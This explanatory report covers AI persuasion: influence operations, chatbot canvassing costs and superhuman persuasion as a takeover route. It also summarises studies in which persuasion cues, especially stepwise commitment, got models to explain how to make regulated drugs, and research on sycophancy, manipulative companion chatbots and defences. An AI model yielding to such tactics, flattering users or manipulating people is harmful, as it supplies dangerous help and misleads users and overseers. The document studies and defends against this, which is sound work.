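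Influence operations, in which a government, company or other group uses fake accounts to sway public opinion, have to attract an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none gained a real audience. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

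Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI persuasion fails even for people with few scruples. It is reasonable evidence about the operations that OpenAI caught, but more skilful operations would be less likely to appear in such a report. The first report is also two years old, and models have improved greatly since. In a more recent example that Tadepalli gives, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement.

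Fraud may be different, because low response rates are less of an obstacle for a scammer than for a political campaign. A campaign needs thousands of people to change their votes, but a scammer who sends 100,000 messages can make a profit if ten people hand over their savings. Those ten will often be lonely or worried about money, and glad to talk. Simon lists fraud among the dangers of persuasive AI.

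### Is attention the bottleneck?

In the laboratory, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects this to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories is of little use if believers never open it.

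The cost of political persuasion supports this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. For $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That gain is useful but modest, given that chatbots make conversation almost free.

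The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to find people who will talk. If one conversation in ten persuades a voter, a cost of $60 per persuaded voter means $6 per conversation, far more than it costs to generate the text. Better arguments would lower the cost per voter by persuading more of the people who talk, but they wouldn't increase the number who open the message.

Tadepalli describes how a few American campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message in the 2026 midterm elections. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation were as persuasive as the overt chat about a basic income, which had an effect of 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain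 only about 36 to 71 supporters. Most voters also have firmer opinions about candidates than about a basic income.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Republicans then lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans. But a party can lose badly and still do better than it would have done without its advertisements, and an effect of about one point would be undetectable when the polls were off by four. AI-generated advertisements are also quite different from the long conversations that persuaded people in experiments.

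One good reply to the bottleneck argument is that chatbots already have people's attention for other purposes, as the study of analysts shows. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would still get about 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade. That is probably less true of people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for, because they may well be undecided.

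Some people also give a chatbot far more attention than any campaign could expect to get. The users in delusional spirals talked to one for hours at a time without being paid, and companion apps attract people who want a friend or partner. The average effect over all users is a poor guide to the effect on these people.

Another reply is that getting attention is itself a skill, and AI may get better at it. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Simon defines persuasion narrowly and treats attention as a separate obstacle, while Linch's broader definition includes getting attention. Linch concludes from AI's small visible influence in the world that its present ability is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. If so, the bottleneck is a weakness of current systems that later ones might overcome. The companion chatbots that kept people from leaving by hinting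 that they had more to say are an early, crude example of AI holding attention.

The most worrying reply concerns AI that can influence people who never start a conversation with it. The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that could target a person's close allies, constituents and nearly all the information they see, so that the person might be unable to avoid its influence. The post also argues that truth would probably not win out, because people seldom change their minds when many of those they trust believe something else. Tadepalli's argument covers only direct communication of the sort the experiments measure, and he notes that an AI in charge of a platform's recommendations could manipulate people in other ways.

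Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, accepts that AI's ability to manipulate people is within the human range today but thinks it is reasonably likely to exceed that of the best human persuaders before long. He sees this ability as central to many of the most likely ways an AI could take over. The field experiment can't settle whether AI will become that persuasive, because it tested current models that could say only a sentence or two at a time. It does show that such an AI would need frequent chances to talk with people about the subject, as well as better arguments. An assistant that people consult about most of their decisions would have those chances without having to seek them.

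## Persuading models to do what they normally refuse

Persuasion also works on chatbots. After a chatbot refuses a request, users can sometimes get an answer by claiming to be a doctor, flattering the model or mentioning a deadline. Meincke and colleagues ran two large studies to measure how much such appeals help.

The cues come from *Influence*, a book by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who worked on both studies. Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request.

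| Principle | How it works on people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | A nurse follows an improper order because the caller claims to be a doctor |
| Commitment | They try to be consistent with what they have already said or done | A woman who has signed a petition against litter agrees to join a clean-up |
| Liking | They help those they like, including those who praise them | A customer buys from a salesman who has complimented his taste |
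| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return favours | A diner leaves a bigger tip after the waiter brings free chocolates |
| Scarcity | They value things more when time or supplies are short | A shopper buys a coat because the sale ends tonight |
| Social proof | They copy what similar people do | A hotel guest reuses a towel after reading that most guests do |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | A manager interviews an applicant from her home town |

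The first example comes from an experiment published in 1966, and the others are everyday illustrations. Some of these cues can also be good reasons. A pharmacist, for example, may have a legitimate use for information about a dangerous drug. But a chatbot usually can't check who is typing, so someone pretending to be a pharmacist can send it the same words a real one would.

### The first study

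In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from the previous year, with two requests that it often refused, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a regulated drug. They ran 28,000 conversations to test seven principles of persuasion, using versions of each prompt with and without the persuasive cue.

The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those with a persuasive cue. Commitment, in which the user first asked for something similar but milder and the model provided it, had the largest effect. It raised compliance from 19% to 100% for the insult request and from under 1% to 100% for the drug request.

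The effect was smaller in another 70,000 conversations, which covered three more insults and two more drugs. The cues raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 39 for the original two requests.

They also tried all seven requests on GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. In 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o always complied even without the cue, and in another 10 it never complied, with or without the cue. In the remaining 27, the cues raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Compliance can't have risen in the other 22, so the average rise over all 49 was at most about 6 points.

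### A larger test on newer models

In the second study, published in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026, Meincke and colleagues tested three newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three had reasoning switched on, so they worked through intermediate steps before answering. The researchers wanted to know whether this would make the models resist the cues.

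This time every request asked how to make a regulated substance. The researchers started with official US lists, grouped the substances by type and tested every candidate on the models. They then chose six, from different groups, that the models sometimes explained how to make and sometimes refused to. Five were drugs, including a stimulant and an opioid, and the sixth was a chemical used to make drugs.

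The researchers used a factorial design for the 126,000 conversations, testing every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version. Each model and substance therefore appeared equally often with and without the cue, so a model that rarely refuses would raise both compliance rates equally.

An AI judge scored each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial compliance meant naming ingredients but leaving out key details, such as quantities. Human raters checked the judge on only 70 conversations, and their scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with the judge's (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). With a sample this small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. Scoring errors would matter most if the judge made more of them on one version of the prompt than on the other.

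Overall, the cues raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the results for each principle, averaged over the three models and six substances.

| Principle | Control | With the cue | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 pp |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 pp |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 pp |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 pp |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 pp |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 pp |
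| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 pp |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's model or one principle, although the commitment principle accounts for about a third of the total rise. Without it, the average rise would be about 12 points.

Some effects were much larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton reports that with one drug, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the question came from a stranger and 66% when it came from a close relative. Across all models and substances, the same change raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average.

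Reasoning did not make the models immune. The researchers did not report a comparison with reasoning switched off, so it is unknown how much it helped. The models, requests and wordings had also changed since the first study, and any of these changes could explain why persuasion had a smaller effect.

### Points, percentages and odds

In the 2026 study, the overall rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about 45% in relative terms.

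A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the odds of an answer with and without a cue. Without a cue, the models answered 35.3 times for every 64.7 refusals, or odds of about 0.55. With a cue, they answered 51.3 times for every 48.7 refusals, or odds of about 1.05. Dividing 1.05 by 0.55 gives an odds ratio of about 1.9.

| Measure | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance without a cue | 33.3% | 35.3% |
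| Compliance with a cue | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Difference | 38.7 pp | 16.0 pp |
| Relative increase | 116% | 45% |
| Odds ratio | about 5 | about 1.9 |

Knowledge at Wharton reported that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" in the 2026 study. The overall rates give an odds ratio slightly below two, though an analysis that adjusted for differences between models and substances might give one above two. The chance of an answer rose by less than half, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that it doubled.

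The online summary of the first study contains the opposite mistake. Meincke and colleagues write there that authority made the model "65% more likely to comply", but compliance, averaged over the two requests, rose by about 65 percentage points, from 18% to 84%, which means it more than quadrupled.

### Compared with simply asking

Control rates in the 2026 study ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every control prompt asked the same models about the same substances. So the ordinary text around a request alone made a large difference.

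The control for commitment was the request alone, which got an answer 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%) all succeeded less often than that. Averaged over all seven principles, the persuasive prompts succeeded 51.3% of the time, only about 4 points more often than the request alone.

The unity prompts show how this can happen. Both versions describe an imaginary scene in which someone walks up and asks the question. Compliance was 23% when that person was a stranger, the control version, and 45% when it was a close relative. But 45% was no higher than compliance with no scene at all. Perhaps the scene made refusal more likely, and making the person a relative offset that effect.

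Matched controls are still right for a psychological question, such as whether a model responds differently to a relative and a stranger, because they keep everything else the same. But they don't show whether the cues help someone get forbidden information. The bare request is a better baseline for that, and compared with it, only three principles helped: commitment by 36 points, social proof by 29 and scarcity by 16.

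Even these gains came only partly from the persuasive cue. Compliance was 57% with the control text for social proof, which already described the request as common. That was 10 points higher than with the bare request, and the cue added another 19 points.

In the 2025 study, the surrounding text had an even larger effect, in the opposite direction. GPT-4o mini almost never answered the bare request for the drug. When the request came with the control text for liking, which was friendly but did not praise the model, it answered 99.9% of the time. This harmless change of wording raised compliance nearly as much as commitment did.

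### Borderline requests and small models

Because the researchers chose substances from the middle of the range, the 16-point effect applies to borderline requests. It may be quite different for requests that models almost always refuse, such as those for help with a biological weapon.

If a cue multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.9 for every request, a compliance rate of 35% would rise to about 51%, but a rate of 1% would rise only to about 1.9%. Nobody has shown that the ratio is the same for every request. Some firm refusals persisted, as in the 10 combinations where GPT-4o never complied, but others did not, as when commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from under 1% to 100%.

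For borderline requests, a persistent user may not need persuasion. If every attempt had a 35.3% chance of success, two plain attempts in separate conversations would produce at least one answer 58% of the time (1 − 0.647²), compared with 51.3% for a single persuasive attempt. The real advantage of trying again would be smaller, because if a model has refused a request about a substance once, that substance is more likely to be one for which it usually refuses.

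The three models were also the small, cheap versions in their companies' ranges, although the researchers call them "frontier reasoning models". The results for GPT-4o suggest that larger models may respond less to these cues, but they come from a pilot on one older model, using prompts written for GPT-4o mini. The 2026 study did not include a large model, so it can't show whether larger models respond less.

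The study also doesn't show how dangerous the additional answers were. Dolan reports that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% and 51.3% of conversations, which suggests that the rates include partial answers without the details needed to follow them. The scoring didn't test whether the methods would work. Chemists would have to check that, and whether the answers contained anything a user couldn't find with an ordinary search.

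### Why the principles can't be ranked

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles by effectiveness, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle. The rises in compliance, in percentage points, show how much the ranking changes between requests.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Drug (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 40.5 | 90.5 | 10 |
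| Commitment | 81.2 | 99.3 | 36 |
| Liking | 21.3 | −0.3 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 10.3 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Scarcity | 71.9 | 29.1 | 9 |
| Social proof | 5.4 | 16.5 | 19 |
| Unity | 44.4 | 24.6 | 22 |

Commitment ranks first each time, but the order of the other principles changes. Social proof was the weakest principle for the insult and the third strongest in the 2026 study. The control version of the insult request already succeeded 90% of the time, so social proof had little room to raise compliance. The order also depends on the measure. In the 2026 study, commitment raised compliance by the most percentage points, but unity had the largest relative increase, from 23% to 45%.

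The persuasive and control prompts also differed more for some principles than for others. For reciprocity, both prompts claimed that the user had done the model a favour, and the persuasive one only made the favour bigger. For commitment, the persuasive prompt added an earlier exchange. A small difference between prompts will probably have a small effect, whatever the principle. Because the commitment control had no earlier exchange, it is also hard to tell whether commitment itself worked or whether any earlier answer about chemistry would have helped.

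In the 2026 study, the researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and adapted it only as needed for each substance. Ranking the principles fairly would require many wordings of each, matched for strength.

Small changes to a prompt could greatly affect compliance. Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that citing a survey of people who recommended an action made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. Yet in their 2025 study, a social proof cue about other language models did raise compliance. They gave Dolan no figures, so it is unclear whether the newer models respond differently or whether the wording made the difference.

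The researchers also said that the newer models often recognised obvious tactics and then complied far less. To test scarcity, they had to hide the time limit among routine technical details. The published results therefore come partly from wordings chosen to avoid detection. They show that each principle can work, but an obvious version could be less effective than no cue.

### Techniques that backfire

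Cialdini also studied the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In his original experiment, published in 1975, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. One explanation is reciprocity. A person who sees the other side give way may feel obliged to do the same.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models, including the three from the *PNAS* study. Each of the 60 requests asked for an opinion that models often decline to give, such as which institution of a certain kind most deserves a particular criticism. The user first demanded a ranking of all the institutions and a declaration that it was objectively correct. After the model replied, normally with a refusal, the user asked only for the single opinion. Jordan compared this with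 asking for the opinion directly, and with asking for it after a harmless question on the same subject.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
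| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique raised compliance on four Claude models compared with asking directly, but lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model than Haiku 4.5, was the most affected, so size doesn't reliably protect a model.

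Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as a property of language models "as a class". None of their three models became clearly more compliant in Jordan's experiment, and one became much less compliant. Jordan used a different technique and asked for opinions instead of recipes, so this doesn't contradict their results. But it suggests that a technique that works on people has to be tested separately on each family of models.

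Jordan's results also confirm how much the choice of control matters. Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model. Compared only with that control, the technique would seem to have raised Haiku 4.5's compliance by 13.5 points, but compliance was 16 points lower than with a direct request.

The effect also depended on what the user asked for. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that the models sometimes refused, taken from public collections of test prompts. Many of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same subject, and the models stopped refusing 263 of them. This had a far larger effect than any persuasive cue in the 2026 study, but the user gets an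 explanation instead of something to use.

Commitment has more independent support. Jordan cites two studies in which users began with harmless requests and gradually moved to harmful ones, succeeding 84% to 94% of the time on average. Commitment also works when chatbots use it on people, as in the petition experiments.

Claims of authority can make models refuse more often, the opposite of the effect in Cialdini's account. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports tests of four small models that organisations can run on their own computers. The researchers added claims of authority, which the models couldn't verify, to harmless requests on legally sensitive subjects. The models refused more often, though the increase was much smaller in German than in French. The researchers suggest that these requests were already close to the boundary of what the models refuse, and that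 the claims pushed them over it. A lawyer who truthfully explains why she needs information may therefore be refused when she would have got an answer without the explanation.

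## Why models give way to persuasion, and what reduces it

Researchers don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but there are three main explanations. Meincke and colleagues favour a "parahuman" account, in which models pick up human social habits by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and trust their relatives. Raters then reward polite, cooperative answers, which may strengthen these habits. If this account is right, cues that work on people should also work on models, even when they contain no useful information. For example, praise for a model's chemistry explanations gives it no reason to trust the user with a drug recipe.

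Another explanation is that cues work as evidence of the user's purpose. A model can't see who is typing, so it has to judge from the text whether a request is innocent. If a user mentions a university course, an innocent purpose becomes more likely. If this explanation is right, a cue should work better the more strongly it supports an innocent purpose, and an empty compliment should have no effect.

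The remaining explanation is that models tend to continue a conversation as it began. Each reply depends on everything before it, so a model that has just answered one chemistry question may be more likely to answer the next. If this is right, the model's earlier replies should affect its next one more than the user's claims about who they are.

More than one of these explanations could be true. People defer to experts partly because experts are usually right, so a model that learned to defer from human writing may also have learned roughly whom to trust.

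### Evidence from forbidden requests

The continuation account best explains commitment, the strongest cue in both of Meincke and colleagues' studies. It also fits research that Jordan cites on attempts to get harmful answers over several messages. The success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. The requests that drew an early refusal may have been more harmful, but in another study, inserting refusals into the conversation also lowered the success rate.

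However, answering a harmless question first made all nine of Jordan's models less compliant, so the simplest version of this account is wrong. Jordan also had the models refuse a large request on an unrelated subject before receiving the smaller one. Compared with asking directly, this raised compliance by 17 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 and 11 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 12 to 31 points on five other models.

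Jordan suggests that a model tends to stick to the position it took in its last reply. A model that refused to declare a ranking objectively correct can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that refused to write instructions would contradict itself by writing shorter ones. This would explain why asking for too much first helped only with requests for opinions, but Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not test it directly.

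The continuation account can't explain the effects of authority or unity, because Meincke and colleagues put those cues in a single message. The evidence account also has trouble explaining the effects of some cues. One authority prompt asked the model to imagine being a chemistry student who got the question from either Marie Curie or a stranger. This gave the model no reason to think the actual user was an expert, yet authority prompts still raised compliance. The scarcity prompt implied that the system was about to shut down, which also isn't evidence that the user's purpose was innocent.

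The parahuman account explains these results most easily. It has the most trouble explaining why asking for too much first, a technique that works on people, worked on some models and backfired on others, even though all were trained on similar human writing. Differences in post-training might explain this.

### Giving up correct answers

Models also abandon correct answers to factual questions, where no safety rule is involved. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it three messages insisting on a particular wrong answer and asked the question again after each one.

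GPT-4o answered 56% of the general-knowledge questions correctly at first but only 27% after the three messages, so it lost about half of its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost 97% of its correct answers. The first message usually lowered accuracy the most.

On the seven open models, repeating the wrong answer worked at least as well as arguing for it, and emotional appeals worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini responded more to arguments. They gave up 41% of their correct answers when the messages cited evidence and 32% when the messages only repeated the wrong answer.

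Models also give way to the same pressure from other AI systems. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that one or more other models had chosen a different answer. One dissenting model reversed 11% of correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test, and a unanimous group of four reversed 23%. On questions that required recalling a specific fact, the group reversed 71%.

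Larger models were no more resistant, but models gave way less on subjects on which they performed well. The group was slightly more persuasive when it gave a brief reason and less persuasive when it expressed great certainty. This suggests that the models responded to the content of a claim as well as to social pressure.

The best evidence that models treat claims as evidence comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, a false claim and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than from the user. They also followed it more often when the source was described as having a better track record. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers,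 models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, which suggests the models weren't agreeing mainly to please the user in that conversation. Training on human ratings may still have taught them to give users' claims too much weight. An unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

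Other results are harder to explain if models weigh evidence carefully. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), simply stating the wrong answer misled models that work with both images and text 58% of the time, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what others think. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were easier to persuade when a user challenged them in conversation than when they assessed arguments as neutral judges. A casual, assertive challenge sometimes worked better than detailed reasoning.

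Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, examined the internals of four families of open models to find out why persuasion changes their answers. They traced the change to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw on. On multiple-choice questions, these heads copied whichever option they were attending to, and keywords in a persuasive passage shifted their attention from the right option to the wrong one.

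Restoring the original attention pattern of the most important head in a Llama 3 model raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points. A model can therefore switch answers suddenly, without gradually losing confidence in the right one. A learned social habit and a judgement about evidence could both act through the same heads, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

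### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could distinguish between the three accounts by keeping one borderline request the same and changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table lists each account's predictions.

| Change | Social habits | Evidence | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a compliment or a deadline | Compliance rises | No change | No change |
| Have the platform confirm the user's profession, instead of relying on the user's word | Little change | Compliance rises | Little change |
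| Attribute the model's earlier answer to a different assistant | Commitment loses its effect | Little change | Commitment keeps most of its effect |

The last change matters because people feel bound by their own commitments, not by a stranger's. If the earlier answer had the same effect whoever wrote it, the model would be following a pattern in the text instead of trying to be consistent. Researchers could also run the tests on an open model before and after it is trained on human ratings, to see whether that training makes it easier to persuade.

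### Newer models and reasoning

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues showed that persuasion techniques from social science could bypass models' safety training. Newer models seem harder to persuade, but Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would "be surprised if the problem ever goes away completely".

Reasoning seems to account for part of the improvement. Models in the 2026 drug study sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which used a different set of persuasion tests, found that the same models were much more resistant with reasoning on than with it off.

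Reasoning can also help a model work out the answer for itself, which is possible for a calculation but not for a fact like someone's date of birth. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models that reasoned first kept more of their correct answers and accepted more valid corrections, but only on subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, reasoning made them more resistant to persuasion, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections.

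Some kinds of reflection can make models less resistant to persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six older models to state their confidence along with each answer. This request made the models easier to mislead in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, whereas people tend to hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly.

### Resisting and accepting

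An easy way to make a model resist persuasion is to make it ignore what people tell it, but then it can't accept valid corrections. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then offers a correction to every answer, which is valid only for the 30 wrong ones. If the model never yields, it keeps its 70 right answers, and if it always yields, it ends up with 30. If it gives up 10 of its right answers but accepts 20 of the valid corrections, it ends up with 80. The conversation improves the model's answers only if it accepts more valid corrections than invalid ones.

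*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides this ability into two parts, and a model can have either without the other. A model is independent of pressure if its answers don't change in response to an assertion of authority, and responsive to evidence if its answers change when the relevant facts do.

Current models often differ more in how readily they yield than in how well they choose when to yield. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. A test that measured only agreement with the user would make Opus 5 look much better and would not show how rarely it accepted good advice.

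Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly criticize tests that count how often a model changes its answer, because the count doesn't separate corrections from abandoned correct answers. When pressed, one of the eleven leading models they tested reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

Many defences against persuasion also make a model resist corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five methods that required an immediate answer, and every method that significantly increased resistance to wrong answers also reduced acceptance of right ones. Reflection, the strongest previously published method, preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the models' correct answers on the broad test but cut their acceptance of corrections by 15.3 points. Shapira and colleagues found that even instructions that warned models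 only about agreeing with the user made them less likely to accept what reliable sources said. They also disabled a tiny set of internal connections that supported sycophancy in open models, and this weakened the models' response to reliable corrections too.

### Training models to judge persuasion

Developers can train models on examples in which the right response is to reject a persuasive argument. Huang and colleagues trained each of their models on 400 examples in which it had previously given way, and taught it to identify the rhetorical tactics used. After this training, GPT-4o mini kept its right answer despite misleading messages in 99% of cases, up from 60%.

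However, instructing GPT-4o mini to keep its correct answers had already raised its robustness to 95%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same instruction raised robustness from 13% to 39%, while training barely helped. The researchers tested the models only against misleading arguments, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still accept a valid correction.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tested both abilities in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each point. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers it led to later, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only from examples of accepting a right one, and a third from an equal mix.

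In one test, the model correctly said that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, but another model insisted on 1998. The version trained only to accept persuasion apologised and changed its answer. In another test, the model wrongly said that only Geoff Hurst had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When another model pointed out that Martin Peters had also scored, the version trained only to resist persuasion insisted that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player. The version trained on examples of both accepting and resisting persuasion got both questions right.

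The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer after each kind of challenge.

| Training | After a misleading challenge | After a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Resist only | 51% | 14% |
| Accept only | 42% | 66% |
| Both | 80% | 69% |

Resist-only training made this model less accurate even after misleading challenges, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. It made the two smaller models more resistant, but again much worse at accepting corrections.

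Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined when a smaller model with balanced training switched answers. It mostly gave whichever answer it assigned the higher probability, its own or the proposed one. This works when the model has some knowledge of the subject, but it offers little protection against a falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability.

Tan and colleagues found the same limit when they trained Llama 3.1 8B. In their safety questions, the model had to choose the one safe answer from several options.

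| Training | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Resist only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Both | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

On safety questions, balanced training gave most of the protection of resist-only training and barely reduced how often the model accepted corrections. On general knowledge, the model still gave up 74% of its right answers, probably because it lacked the information needed to tell good corrections from bad ones. The test questions and arguments closely resembled those used in training, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar kinds of persuasion.

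*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that examples of resisting pressure and accepting good evidence aren't enough to teach a model to judge a source's reliability. It adds examples in which the model should reject a claim because its source is described as unreliable.

Sun and colleagues instead made a small correction to the attention heads they had identified. This raised accuracy under misleading persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and left about 95% of the models' normal correct answers unchanged. In a second task, the models had to choose the best web page, and one page contained an instruction to favour it. Here the correction left only 68% to 82% of normal choices unchanged. The persuasive passages in the factual task always supported a wrong answer, so the correction may work partly by making the models ignore all persuasion.

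### Checks outside the conversation

Refusing the most dangerous requests, whatever the user argues, has little downside. Nothing a user types about their job or family should persuade a public chatbot to help with a biological weapon, so a developer can use a check that ignores such claims.

One such check is a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. Jordan counted blocks by AI companies' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, because no further conversation could change them. But a classifier may also be a language model, and if it reads the whole conversation, it is exposed to the same persuasion. A classifier that examines only the answer avoids this problem, since a recipe for a weapon is equally dangerous whoever asked for it.

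The main drawback of classifiers is that they block some harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 would be dangerous, and the classifier would block about 5,000 harmless ones.

Another check is to remove the compliments, deadlines and claims about the user, and see whether the model would answer the bare request. *Challenging the Evaluator* gives some indirect support, since models were harder to persuade when they judged arguments outside a conversation. In the 2026 drug study, answering only when the bare request also passed would have removed much of the effect of commitment. Almost half of the requests would still have gotten through, because the models often answered even without persuasion.

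Removing the context can also remove a good reason to answer, such as a pharmacist's truthful description of their job, and it makes a follow-up such as "how much?" meaningless. Checking each message separately can miss a harmful purpose that becomes clear only over several messages.

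## Tests, company policies and laws on AI persuasion

Developers can't sensibly train a model to refuse all persuasion, the way they can train it to refuse requests for drug recipes, because people use chatbots to write charity appeals and job applications. Instead, they test before release how persuasive a model is, which causes it will argue for, and whether it manipulates people.

### Tests before release

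The easiest test to run compares a model's arguments with human ones. OpenAI did this with posts from r/ChangeMyView, but its raters judged how convincing a message looked, so the test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A percentile score also stops being useful once a model beats almost everyone, because it doesn't show whether the model is slightly better than the best forum member or far better.

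Live contests with experts don't have these problems, but Hackenburg and colleagues took about seven months to run theirs. Leading companies now release new models less than seven months apart.

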